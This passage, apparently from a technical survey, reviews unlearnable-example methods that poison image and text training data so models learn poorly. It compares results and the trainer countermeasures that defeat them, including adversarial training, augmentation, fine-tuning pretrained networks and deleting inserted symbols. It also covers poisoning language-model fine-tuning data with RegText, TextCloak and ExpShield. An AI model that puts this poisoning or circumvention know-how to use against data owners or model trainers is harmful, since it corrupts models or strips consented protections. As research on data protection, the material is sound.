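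| Error-minimizing noise | 52.96 | 54.43 | 75.47 | 38.48 | 74.20 |
| Adversarial poison | 50.86 | 51.91 | 75.07 | 38.51 | 73.76 |
| DeepConfuse | 53.72 | 51.11 | 73.13 | 34.41 | 55.12 |
| Clusters, ResNet-50 surrogate | 12.21 | 33.57 | 55.29 | 20.38 | 54.80 |
| Clusters, CLIP surrogate | 4.69 | 4.74 | 19.07 | 3.89 | 39.78 |

The version with CLIP beat the older methods on all six datasets and all three networks tested, by a wide margin on most datasets. On the ImageNet subset, though, it left models with 39.78% accuracy, where guessing gives 1%. The ResNet-50 version was about level with DeepConfuse on that subset, and it did worse when the trainer used a RegNetX network, leaving 56.10% accuracy against 49.88% for DeepConfuse. These results contradict the paper's claim that both versions consistently beat the older methods by a huge margin.

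The researchers also varied the labels by merging the 37 breeds in the Pets dataset into as few as five classes, grouping breeds whose names a language model represented similarly. Both versions of the method kept accuracy close to random guessing throughout. But merging is easier for the data's owner to defend against than other kinds of relabeling, and the experiment did not test dividing the breeds more finely or sorting the photographs by something unrelated to breed, such as their background.

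The researchers also uploaded perturbed car photographs to two commercial training services. Models trained on clean photographs reached 48.45% accuracy on Microsoft Azure and 83.74% on Baidu PaddlePaddle. Error-minimizing noise reduced these to 44.06% and 44.40%. The clusters method with a vision-transformer version of CLIP reduced them to 22.47% and 11.49%, although the Azure figure is still almost half of the clean accuracy. The test is valuable because the researchers did not know which networks the services used, but it covered only one dataset and the services' fastest training option.

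#### What the network learns from clustered noise

*Unlearnable Clusters* reports that a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed Pets images had over 60% accuracy on test images that also carried the noise. The researchers conclude that the noise had hidden the real data from the network, but the accuracy suggests that the network also learned from the real data. There were ten noise patterns for 37 breeds. If the breeds are equally common, a network that relied on the pattern alone could name at most one breed per pattern correctly, for an accuracy of 10/37, or 27%.

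The network must therefore have learned to distinguish breeds by their appearance, but could do so only when the noise was present. This makes the protection more fragile than it looks, because a trainer who estimated the ten patterns, perhaps by averaging similar images, could try adding them to new photographs before classifying them. The paper does not test this countermeasure.

### Other tasks

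A trainer may want a model for tasks other than classification. Ye and colleagues studied this with Taskonomy, a dataset that provides several kinds of labels for the same images. They trained one network on four tasks at once: classifying the scene, finding keypoints, estimating the distance to each point, and dividing the image into regions (segmentation). They tested error-minimizing noise, autoregressive noise and One-Pixel Shortcut, which alters a single pixel in the same way in all images of a class.

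The noise had little effect on the trained models, which still did well at tasks such as segmentation. Ye and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between tasks, since a perturbation that lowers the loss on one task may not lower it on another. The amount of information in the labels probably matters too. A model can predict the label "kitchen" from a pattern shared by all kitchen photographs, but that pattern can't indicate where a table ends or how far away the wall is, because these differ between photographs. Noise designed for segmentation has to affect the label of every pixel.

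This result is a clear reason not to call images unlearnable without naming a task, but how widely it applies is less clear. The evidence comes from a small version of one dataset, and the network learned all four tasks together, so labels from one task may have helped it with the others. Ye and colleagues also describe the segmentation task as semantic, meaning naming the object at each pixel, but they list it only as "2D" segmentation.

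*MTL-UE* (2025) introduces a framework for making unlearnable examples that protect data used for several tasks at once. A data owner who uses these examples should compare the performance of a model trained on them with that of a model trained on clean images, separately for each task, because an average over the tasks could hide one that the network still learns.

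## When the trainer changes the training recipe

A company that gets a poor model from protected images can change the training recipe while keeping the same network architecture, dataset and labels. It can alter the images more heavily during training, train on adversarial examples, learn features without labels, or start from pretrained weights. The data owner has to prepare for all of these.

### Augmentation

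Most trainers already flip and crop their images at random, but this does little to weaken the noise. Mixup goes further by blending pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions. For example, a blend of 70% cat and 30% ship photograph is labeled 70% "cat" and 30% "ship".

Huang and colleagues found that Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.51% with sample-wise error-minimizing noise, but only to 17.63% with class-wise noise. Class-wise noise remains effective because Mixup blends it in exactly the same proportions as the labels. For example, an image labeled 70% cat and 30% ship contains the cat pattern at 70% strength and the ship pattern at 30%. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise depends partly on the image it was made for, so blending in another image probably disrupts it.

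This dependence varies between methods. Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisons are also sample-wise, yet Mixup left accuracy at only 15.86%.

A trainer can also choose augmentations specifically to disrupt the noise. UEraser makes several randomly altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. If a network has learned to predict the label from the noise, its loss stays low on versions where the noise is still detectable. The version with the highest loss is therefore likely to be one in which the augmentation has damaged the noise.

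In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this countermeasure on their own method, DUNE, and twelve others. The table gives the clean test accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for DUNE and eight of the others.

| Noise | Ordinary training | High-loss augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Colored patches | 22.73 | 85.93 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 18.26 | 82.08 |
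| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 31.41 | 66.46 |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.68 | 45.83 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 25.81 | 43.34 |
| Stable error-minimizing noise | 15.94 | 39.29 |
| GUE | 11.71 | 31.28 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 9.42 | 22.79 |
| DUNE | 13.26 | 19.55 |

Error-minimizing noise and colored patches lost most of their effect, while self-ensemble protection kept most of its effect. Some results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for GUE was almost 17 points over three runs, so a single run would be a poor measure of its effect. The class-targeted poison was already much weaker under ordinary training than in Fowl and colleagues' experiments, where it reduced accuracy to 7.25%, so its result here may understate the method's strength.

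DUNE's advantage also shrank on larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, models trained on data with DUNE's noise reached only 6.78% accuracy under ordinary training, but 49.22% with high-loss augmentation. With the same augmentation, models trained on data with error-minimizing noise reached 53.40%.

*ARMOR* (2025) offers a way to make noise that survives augmentation. The data owner augments the images while computing the noise and picks an augmentation for each class, preferring those that change the distribution of the images least. The surrogate model also contains a module that relates distant parts of an image, which should help it imitate the effect of augmentation on other networks. The trainer still has the advantage of choosing augmentations after the noise is fixed.

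### Why adversarial training works

In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs each image afresh at every step to raise the loss, then updates the weights on the result. Tao and colleagues argue that this limits the harm that small perturbations can do. The core of the argument takes one line. Suppose the owner releases x + δ, where no entry of δ exceeds ε, and the trainer allows its own perturbation a to be as large as r. If r is at least ε, then a = −δ is one of the trainer's options, and it restores the clean image. The worst case is at least as bad as this one, so

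$$\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta),y)\ \le\ \max_{\|a\|_\infty\le r}\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta+a;\theta),y).$$

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the right-hand side. A network for which this loss is low on the released images must therefore also have a low loss on the clean originals, whatever method the owner used to perturb them.

The bound covers only the clean versions of the training images, so accuracy on new images still depends on ordinary generalization. It also guarantees little if the adversarial loss stays high, as it often does on photographs. Adversarial training still works well in experiments. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially with r = 8/255 and reached 85.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 85.56% with class-wise noise. Fowl and colleagues reported 83.01% for their adversarial poisons.

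The condition on r also matters. One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel by far more than 8 levels, and when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used adversarial training against it, accuracy was only 11.77%. Using orthogonal projection on the same images raised accuracy to 87.94%.

In the same experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean data from 94.37% to 87.16%. Each update also needed three extra passes through the network to find the perturbation, so training takes roughly four times as much computation. A company would probably accept these drawbacks only if it already suspected that the images carried noise.

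### Robust error-minimizing noise

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tried to make noise that keeps even the adversarial loss low. They add the trainer's attack to the min-min objective:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\rho_u}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\max_{\|a\|_\infty\le\rho_a}\mathcal{L}\big(F(t(x_i+\delta_i)+a;\theta),y_i\big)\Big].$$

Here ρᵤ limits the owner's noise, ρₐ limits the simulated attack, and t is a random transformation such as a crop or flip. For each noise step, the owner draws several transformations and runs projected gradient descent on each transformed image to find the a that most increases the loss. The owner then averages the resulting gradients and moves the noise in the direction that lowers the average loss. The surrogate network also trains on the attacked images.

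The owner's perturbation limit must be larger than the attack's. Otherwise, the attack can cancel the noise, and the adversarial loss cannot fall below the loss on the clean image. In the linear classifier used earlier, noise of 8/255 raised the margin by 0.96. An attack of 4/255 lowers it by 0.48, leaving half the effect, and an attack of 8/255 removes the whole effect.

In that linear case, ordinary error-minimizing noise is already the best defense against the attack, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so the owner has to simulate the attack while computing the noise.

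The table shows the clean test accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the size of the trainer's attack increases. Every dataset carries noise of up to 8/255. For robust and stable noise, the owner knew the attack size.

| Trainer's attack | Clean data | Error-minimizing | Class-targeted poison | Robust | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 15.18 | 13.00 |
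| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 14.28 | 12.16 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 25.41 | 11.49 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 30.85 | 20.91 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 48.16 | 31.92 |

Adversarial training with an attack of 1/255 was enough to undo the adversarial poisons, and 3/255 nearly undid error-minimizing noise. Tao and colleagues' bound does not explain these results because it applies only from 8/255 upwards. Noise that was not designed to withstand adversarial training evidently fails against attacks much smaller than the trainer would need to cancel it completely.

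Robust noise still held accuracy 41 points below the clean figure at 4/255, but only when it was made with the random transformations. When Fu and colleagues left them out, accuracy rose from 48.16% to 89.41%, because the trainer's flips and crops broke the protection. They conclude that noise made without the transformations has no protective ability, but this is true only under adversarial training. With ordinary training, models trained on the same noise reached only 18.55% accuracy, compared with 27.09% for noise made with the transformations.

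The trainer's choice of radius matters even more when some of the images are clean. Fu and colleagues added robust noise made for attacks of 4/255 to 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean. At a training radius of 2/255, the full mix gave 82.98% accuracy, slightly below the 83.37% from the clean images alone, so the protected images did not help the trainer. At 4/255, the mix gave 88.09%, compared with 79.41% from the clean images alone. By the leakage formula, the protected images provided 86% of their normal value at this larger radius.

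### Stable noise and the unknown radius

Robust noise takes a lot of computation to make because every noise step contains a whole attack. In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023; not the group that made PIL) tested which part of the procedure needs the attack. Making robust noise for CIFAR-10 took them 22 hours and left 46.72% accuracy under adversarial training. When they attacked only the images used to train the surrogate, the time fell to 6 hours and the protection improved, with accuracy falling to 37.90%. When they kept the attack only in the noise step, accuracy was 88.28% and the protection was gone.

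The benefit therefore comes from a surrogate that resists attacks. Attacking the noise as well seems to hurt, perhaps because the noise adapts too closely to one kind of worst case. Stable error-minimizing noise keeps the adversarially trained surrogate but replaces the attack in the noise step with random perturbations drawn uniformly within the same limit. This takes no extra gradient steps and exposes the noise to more varied changes. In the same comparison, it reduced accuracy to 30.26% and again took 6 hours.

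The owner does not know which adversarial training radius the trainer will choose. Liu and colleagues write that a mismatch weakens protection slightly, but some of their results show a much larger loss. Against adversarial training at 4/255, noise made with random perturbations of 4/255 limited accuracy to 31.92%. Accuracy was 35.63% with noise made at 2/255, but 62.09% at 3/255 and 67.52% at 1/255. The jump at 3/255 has no obvious cause and suggests that the results vary a lot between runs.

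The choice of network also matters. Liu and colleagues made stable noise with a ResNet-18 and trained a DenseNet-121 on data with that noise at 4/255. The DenseNet-121 reached 77.85% accuracy, not far below its 83.27% on clean data. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 reached 57.11% with stable noise and 57.14% without it. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, adversarial training on data with stable noise gave 32.43% accuracy for a ResNet-18 but 65.03% for a VGG19.

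Stable noise protected face photographs well. Liu and colleagues took ten people from FaceScrub, with 1,020 training photographs in all, and trained adversarially at a radius of 4/255. Training on clean photographs gave 50.56% accuracy, compared with 11.11% with stable noise and 11.48% with robust noise. Ordinary error-minimizing noise held accuracy to 19.72%, much better protection than it gave on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. The test is too small to establish that faces are easier to protect, but it suggests that CIFAR-10 results may not apply to portraits.

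### The reply to robust noise

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported that adversarial training with different settings can also learn from data protected by robust noise. With a radius of 8/255 and a three-step attack, their ResNet-18 reached 87.07% accuracy, compared with 26.86% under ordinary training. Training on clean data with the same recipe gave 87.16%, so the noise had almost no effect.

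They attribute the difference to the training settings in general. The radius is the most likely cause, because at 8/255 it equals the limit on the noise, so the attack can cancel the noise completely. Fu and colleagues had themselves said that the noise limit must be larger than the attack radius, and they tested radii only up to 4/255. The reply doesn't contradict their results, but the results lose most of their practical value because a trainer is free to choose 8/255. The owner could respond with stronger noise, but it would be easier to see.

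DUNE instead uses noise that goes beyond the range the trainer's attack covers. Its noise has two parts. One is a class-targeted perturbation within 8/255, computed on several saved copies of a network. The other shifts the red, green and blue values of the whole image by a fixed amount for each class. Measures of visual similarity, rather than the 8/255 bound, limit this color shift.

Adversarial training raised accuracy with DUNE only to 24.96%, compared with 59.12% for robust noise. Nearly all of this difference is due to DUNE's color shift. When Wang and colleagues used the pixel noise alone, adversarial training reached 77.50%, while the color shift alone held it to 28.96%. Because the color shift exceeds 8/255, comparing DUNE with methods that keep every change within that limit is not quite fair. A trainer who knows about the shift can also normalize the colors of each image, which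 brought accuracy to 67.97% when combined with JPEG compression.

### Contrastive learning

In contrastive learning, which needs no labels, the trainer makes two random views of each image, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colors. The network learns to give the two views similar features and to tell them apart from views of other images. A common form of the loss for one view is

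$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)+\sum_k\exp(s_k/\tau)},$$

where s⁺ is the similarity to the other view of the same image, the sₖ are the similarities to views of other images, and τ is a constant. Afterwards, the trainer usually fits a simple classifier to the finished features, which takes far fewer labels.

Noise that encodes the label often fails here, because recognizing the class from a shared pattern does not help the network tell one cat photograph from another. Suppose τ = 0.5, two views of a cat have a similarity of 0.9, and three other images each have a similarity of 0.1 to the first view. The loss is 0.47. If one of the other images is also a cat and the network relies on the shared "cat" pattern, that image's similarity might rise to 0.9. The loss would then rise to 0.88, so training pushes the network away from the pattern. The heavy cropping and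 color changes weaken the noise further.

He, Zha and Katabi (2023), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, respond by computing error-minimizing noise for the contrastive loss itself. The noise gives the network an easy way to match two views of an image without learning what the image shows. Because the trainer will augment the images, the owner backpropagates through the augmentations and both views.

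This approach is slow because it requires contrastive training while making the noise. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, keep the ordinary supervised loss but augment the images as heavily as contrastive learning does. Noise that lowers the supervised loss under such augmentation also tends to lower the contrastive loss. They apply the idea to both error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisons.

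*Transferable Availability Poisoning* (2023) observes that poisons lose much of their effect when the trainer uses a different learning method from the owner's. It updates the noise by alternating between the gradients of a supervised loss and a contrastive loss, so that one perturbation works against both kinds of learning. Ren and colleagues' transferable unlearnable examples are also meant to work against both.

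All these methods depend on the network learning its features from the protected images. A trainer can get around these protections by using features a network has already learned from other images.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

A trainer today is most likely to fine-tune a pretrained network. The trainer downloads a network already trained on a large dataset, replaces its last layer to fit the new labels, and continues training at a low learning rate. This takes fewer labeled images and less computation than starting from random weights. Unlike adversarial training, a company would use it even if it had never heard of unlearnable examples.

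Li and colleagues showed in 2026 that starting from pretrained weights defeats most methods for making unlearnable examples. They fine-tuned all the layers of networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent, with a ResNet-18 trained from random weights for comparison.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, random weights | CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-18 | House numbers, pretrained ResNet-18 |
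|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10 | 86.48 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67 | 82.72 | 85.68 | 55.20 | 41.15 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 15.18 | 74.46 | 85.06 | 55.22 | 76.45 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.42 | 61.82 | 57.54 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
| Colored patches | 13.54 | 54.20 | 65.00 | 36.98 | 38.91 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 71.42 | 54.09 | 39.68 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 14.82 | 20.77 | 14.37 |

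On CIFAR-100, error-minimizing noise lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, GUE held accuracy to 23.17%, but accuracy rose to 71.42% when the network was changed to a ResNet-50. The setup favored the data owner, who computed each perturbation with the same architecture that the trainer used.

The trainer may be able to do better still, since the clean accuracy of 84.10% on CIFAR-10 is well below what a ResNet-18 reaches when trained from random weights.

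A pretrained network already has features that separate cats from ships. At the start of training, it can lower its loss through those features as easily as through the noise. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily. The house-number results are also consistent with this explanation, since features learned from ImageNet's photographs of objects and animals should be less useful for reading digits. Error-minimizing noise reduced accuracy on house numbers from 90.96% to 37.55%. However, robust noise was weaker on house numbers than on CIFAR-10, so the similarity between the pretraining data and the new dataset cannot be the only factor.

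The owner cannot solve the problem just by using a pretrained surrogate. When Li and colleagues did this for error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. With robust noise, accuracy fell more, from 74.46% to 56.08%, but the model was still useful.

### Binding noise to the wrong label

A pretrained surrogate already classifies a cat photograph with little loss, so error-minimizing noise for "cat" has little to add. BAIT instead gives the noise a task that the photograph makes harder. With θ′ for the surrogate's weights after one trial training step, its two levels are

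$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta_y;\theta),y\big),\qquad \min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta_k;\theta'),k\big),\quad k\ne y.$$

The second level succeeds only if the noise for "ship" (k) affects the surrogate's prediction more than everything it has learned about cats (y). The released ship photographs carry the same noise with the correct label, so the trainer's network again learns to use the noise as the easiest way to predict the label.

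A generator network produces noise for each image, and the owner averages the noise within each class. The owner makes the task harder in stages by changing the wrong class. It is first the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the true one, then a random class, and finally the least similar class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68% with the first stage alone, 20.60% with the first two, and 14.40% with all three.

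BAIT's noise also worked on networks with other pretraining. With a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 20.58%. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, accuracy was 24.91% with noise that the owner had optimized on CIFAR-10, compared with between 44% and 48% for five other methods. Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 14.40% to 21.08% for BAIT, and from 23.17% to 34.48% for GUE.

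BAIT is the most effective method against fine-tuning so far, but it uses one pattern per class, so a trainer would have good reason to try orthogonal projection on it.

### Frozen early layers and channel-level noise

Trainers sometimes freeze part of a pretrained network, leaving those weights unchanged during fine-tuning. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* found that freezing the early layers weakens the protection most. With autoregressive noise on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 12.41% accuracy with the last two of its four blocks frozen and 79.27% with the first two frozen. Freezing only the first block gave 33.61%, so a small change in the recipe can change accuracy by tens of points.

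The researchers attribute this to the early layers filtering out the noise. Early layers trained on natural photographs respond mainly to broad, smooth structure, while most of the noise lies in finer detail. In the first two stages of the frozen network, the features of clean and perturbed images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. The noise barely reached the later layers, so those layers had to learn from the photograph. When the researchers pretrained the early layers to be more selective, accuracy with error-minimizing noise rose as high as 80.57%.

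Li and colleagues froze no layers and the protection still failed, so filtering cannot be the whole explanation. Useful features in the later layers must also help the trainer.

The method that follows from this explanation, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), tries to make noise that passes the filter. The owner trains a surrogate for a few steps on perturbed images while keeping its early layers close to those of a pretrained reference network. The comparison uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together. With G for the Gram matrix, gₛ for the surrogate's early layers and g_ref for the reference network's, the surrogate minimizes

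$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(F(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|G(g_s(x+\delta))-G(g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x))\big\|_F^2.$$

The owner then takes a signed gradient step on the noise to lower only the classification loss, and restores the surrogate's earlier weights. The second term so shapes the noise only indirectly. If the surrogate's early layers behave like pretrained ones, only noise that passes through them can lower the loss.

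The table gives a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy in percent. In the pretrained columns, the network started from ImageNet weights and its early layers stayed frozen.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, random weights | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, random weights | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 18.47 | 65.19 | 7.42 | 64.27 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91 | 64.05 | 4.19 | 63.48 |
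| GUE | 13.62 | 55.29 | 9.71 | 64.55 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 17.25 | 50.42 | 11.33 | 40.66 |
| SSC | 12.34 | 32.96 | 5.58 | 24.39 |

On CIFAR-10, SSC reduced accuracy to 32.96%, roughly half the accuracy with error-minimizing noise. That is still more than three times the rate from random guessing, and a pretrained VGG-11 reached 42.17%. With the more selective early layers, accuracy rose to between 45% and 55%.

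The researchers also computed noise directly on pretrained weights. Accuracy was 28% when the trainer started from those same weights, but at least 45% with other pretrained weights. An owner preparing for fine-tuning should therefore test her noise on several pretrained networks, both with every layer trainable and with the early layers frozen. BAIT's results come from training every layer and SSC's from freezing the early layers, so neither method's results show how it would perform in the other setting.

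## Text, sound, time series, graphs and 3D data

The 8/255 bound used for images limits how much each pixel value can change, so it doesn't apply to a sentence or a social network. For each new kind of data, the owner has to decide what to change and how to keep the change from bothering the people who use the data. Text is the hardest case because the smallest possible change is to a character or a word, and readers notice either.

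### Searching for a replacement word

*Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) adapted error-minimizing noise to text. Projected gradient descent doesn't work on text because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence.

They replaced the gradient step with a search. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. One forward and one backward pass through the surrogate give the gradient g of the loss for the embedding at every position. Replacing the word w with the word s then changes the loss by approximately

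$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx(e_s-e_w)\cdot g,$$

where e stands for an embedding. A single matrix multiplication scores all the words in the vocabulary at all positions. The owner picks the replacement with the lowest score that meets the constraints. Li and colleagues changed only one word per text. For movie reviews, they also required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Their own formula leaves out the old word's embedding, which makes no difference at a single position but can change the ranking between positions.

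As an example with invented numbers, suppose the sentence "a charming film" is labeled positive and embeddings have only two numbers. The embedding of "charming" is (0.8, 0.1), and the gradient there is (−0.1, −0.5).

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Similarity to "charming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | (0.9, 0.2) | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| award-winning | (0.6, 0.9) | −0.38 | 0.65 |
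| Tuesday | (−0.5, 1.2) | −0.42 | −0.27 |

Replacing "charming" with "Tuesday" would lower the loss most, but the two words are too different, so the search picks "award-winning". Li and colleagues saw the same replacement in their experiments. When they raised the threshold to 0.9, the search picked "lovely" instead, but it ran much more slowly and the noise protected the text poorly.

Even with the threshold at 0.5, the results could be absurd. In one review, "humor and lightness" became "humor and commander-in-chief". The formula also gives only a rough estimate. For an untrained surrogate, the predicted fall in loss was 0.0004, but the actual fall was 0.0098.

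### What the noise turned out to be

As with images, the procedure alternates between training the surrogate and updating the noise. The first set of replacements, computed on an untrained surrogate, already made the text unlearnable. On two of the three datasets it worked better than the last set, so the alternation may be unnecessary.

Li and colleagues found the reason by counting the replacement words. In each class of AG-News, a collection of news articles in four classes, five words accounted for 91% to 100% of the first replacements, and no two classes shared any of these words. In SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage, the changed word was always next to the answer. The search had in effect produced class-wise noise, with a few words that indicate the label or the answer's position.

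An owner can add such a signal by hand. Li and colleagues ended positive reviews with "!" and negative ones with "@", and put a symbol beside each answer in SQuAD. These marks stopped the language models BERT and RoBERTa from learning the tasks. In another test, only the "World" articles in AG-News carried a symbol. BERT then classified 1.5% of clean World articles correctly, compared with 93% of the other articles.

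Both models were pretrained, and pretraining makes much of the noise designed for images ineffective. A pretrained language model, however, processes an added symbol as a separate unit, so its early layers may be less likely to filter it out. When BERT was trained on the marked reviews, its gradients fell almost to zero after about 250 steps. This is further evidence that the "nothing to learn" explanation applies to the later part of training.

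The symbols also worked fairly well when some of the text was clean. The table shows how many points the score rose when the protected texts were added to the clean part, and how many it would have risen if the same texts had no symbols.

| Dataset | Protected share | Gain with symbols | Gain without symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 95% | +1 | +6 |
| Movie reviews | 90% | +1 | +4 |
| Movie reviews | 80% | 0 | +2 |
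| SQuAD | 80% | −9 | +12 |

The review figures are too coarse to calculate leakage precisely, but in SQuAD the marked passages clearly made the model worse. But a trainer who notices the symbols can delete them. The search also took about four hours for 3,200 news articles, so adding symbols by hand is the only practical version for most people.

### Rare words for language models

Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, hide the signal in ordinary words. Their method, RegText, needs no surrogate and neither minimizes nor maximizes a loss. It looks for words that appear mostly with one label but are rare overall, such as a director's name that occurs only in positive reviews. Each word w gets a score for each label y:

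$$\log_2\frac{p(w,y)^3}{p(w)\,p(y)}-2\log_2(1+F_w).$$

The first term is high when the word and the label often occur together. The second, where F is the number of times the word appears, lowers the score of frequent words. This keeps out words such as "good", which really express the label. The owner inserts the top-scoring words at random places in texts with that label.

The method adds at most ten words to each text. The paper gives the rate as 1% of the text's length, but under its rounding rule a text of fewer than 100 words would get none. An owner should therefore check this setting before using the method. As a measure of what readers notice, Java and colleagues report that 3% to 4% of sentences gained a grammatical error.

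They fine-tuned six language models on three datasets. The table gives a selection of the results in percent, calculated from the changes they report.

| Dataset | Model | Before fine-tuning | After clean data | After protected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb movie reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 91.57 | 97.79 | 87.47 |
| IMDb movie reviews | Mistral 7B Instruct | 94.70 | 97.00 | 74.00 |
| AG-News | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.47 | 91.00 | 38.00 |
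| AG-News | GPT-4o-mini | 77.89 | 98.02 | 83.50 |
| Mixed polarity tasks | Mistral 7B | 15.44 | 66.06 | 57.94 |

Accuracy before fine-tuning is an important baseline because a language model can often do the task already. Fine-tuning on protected data made the model less accurate than it was before in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. On the polarity tasks, Mistral 7B still got 84% of the improvement that clean data would have given it.

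Java and colleagues also report that RegText beats the error-minimizing replacements of Li and colleagues, but the comparison is unfair. The search for those replacements was so slow that Java and colleagues applied it to only 3,200 of 96,000 news articles and 500 of 22,500 movie reviews. Noise on 2% or 3% of a dataset could hardly lower accuracy. For RegText, they tested only protected shares of 80% to 100%, and left the shortest texts unprotected rather than a random sample.

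### Rewriting whole questions

Both symbols and rare words rely on labels, which open-ended tasks don't have. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, train a language model to rewrite each question so that other models learn badly from it. The method maximizes error on clean held-out questions, so it returns to the owner's real two-level objective:

1. The rewriting model produces four versions of a batch of questions and leaves the answers unchanged.
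2. For each version, a fresh copy of a surrogate language model takes one fine-tuning step.
3. The owner measures each copy's loss on a few clean questions, usually eight. A higher loss earns a higher reward.
4. A version loses reward if its meaning or fluency falls below a limit.
5. The rewriting model is updated to favor the versions that scored above the average of the four.

Two scores replace the pixel bound. The first measures whether the meaning is preserved. A separate network turns the original and protected texts into lists of numbers, whose cosine similarity should be at least 0.9 on average. The second measures fluency using perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. The ratio of the original text's perplexity to the protected text's should also be at least 0.9 on average, so perplexity may rise from 18 to 20 without a penalty. Three people and three language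 models also rated samples on a three-point scale. Protected questions scored 2.91 for usefulness, compared with 2.99 for the originals.

The table gives scores in percent for Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on at most 1,200 examples per dataset.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After clean data | After protected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
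| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 |

The science and medical questions account for about three quarters of the average drop. On MATH, the model still got 78% of the improvement that clean data would have given it.

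The results for partial protection are more surprising, because most image methods lose nearly all their effect long before the protected share falls to 20%. Zhao and colleagues protected 20% of a 1,000-question training set and filled the rest with clean questions from a similar dataset. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 40.8% on science and from 62.7% to 32.0% on medicine. When the clean questions came from the same dataset, accuracy fell to 49.2% on science and 31.3% on medicine.

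Some of the drop may come from how the answers were scored. Before fine-tuning, the language model Phi-4 got only 18.6% on the four-option science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its answers were probably in a form the scoring did not recognize, and training on protected data could cause the same problem. In another test, adding five random tokens (words or pieces of words) to each MMLU-Pro question cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 55.6% to 12.3%, lower than the 16.5% with TextCloak. An owner relying on the 20% result should first check how many answers were marked wrong only because of their format.

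### Memorization and pretraining

A writer may care less about a model's accuracy than about whether it can repeat her text. *ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding characters that a web page doesn't display, such as zero-width characters. It keeps every original character in place and limits the number of additions relative to the length of the text. The method is meant to maximize the trained model's loss on the original text without changing the model's general performance.

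Liu and colleagues measure success by "instance exploitation", which is how much training on a text raises its predictability to the model, relative to other texts. If 1% of texts are at least as predictable as this one after training, but 10% would have been had the model never seen it, its instance exploitation is ln(0.10/0.01), or about 2.3. Perfect protection gives zero or less. ExpShield brought the measure close to zero, but it relies on the trainer making no effort to remove the hidden characters.

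Neither RegText nor TextCloak has been tested at pretraining scale. Both teams fine-tuned already trained language models on small datasets. ExpShield doesn't fill this gap, since it isn't meant to lower a model's accuracy. One owner's text would also be a tiny share of pretraining data, far below the 20% that Zhao and colleagues tested.

### Sound

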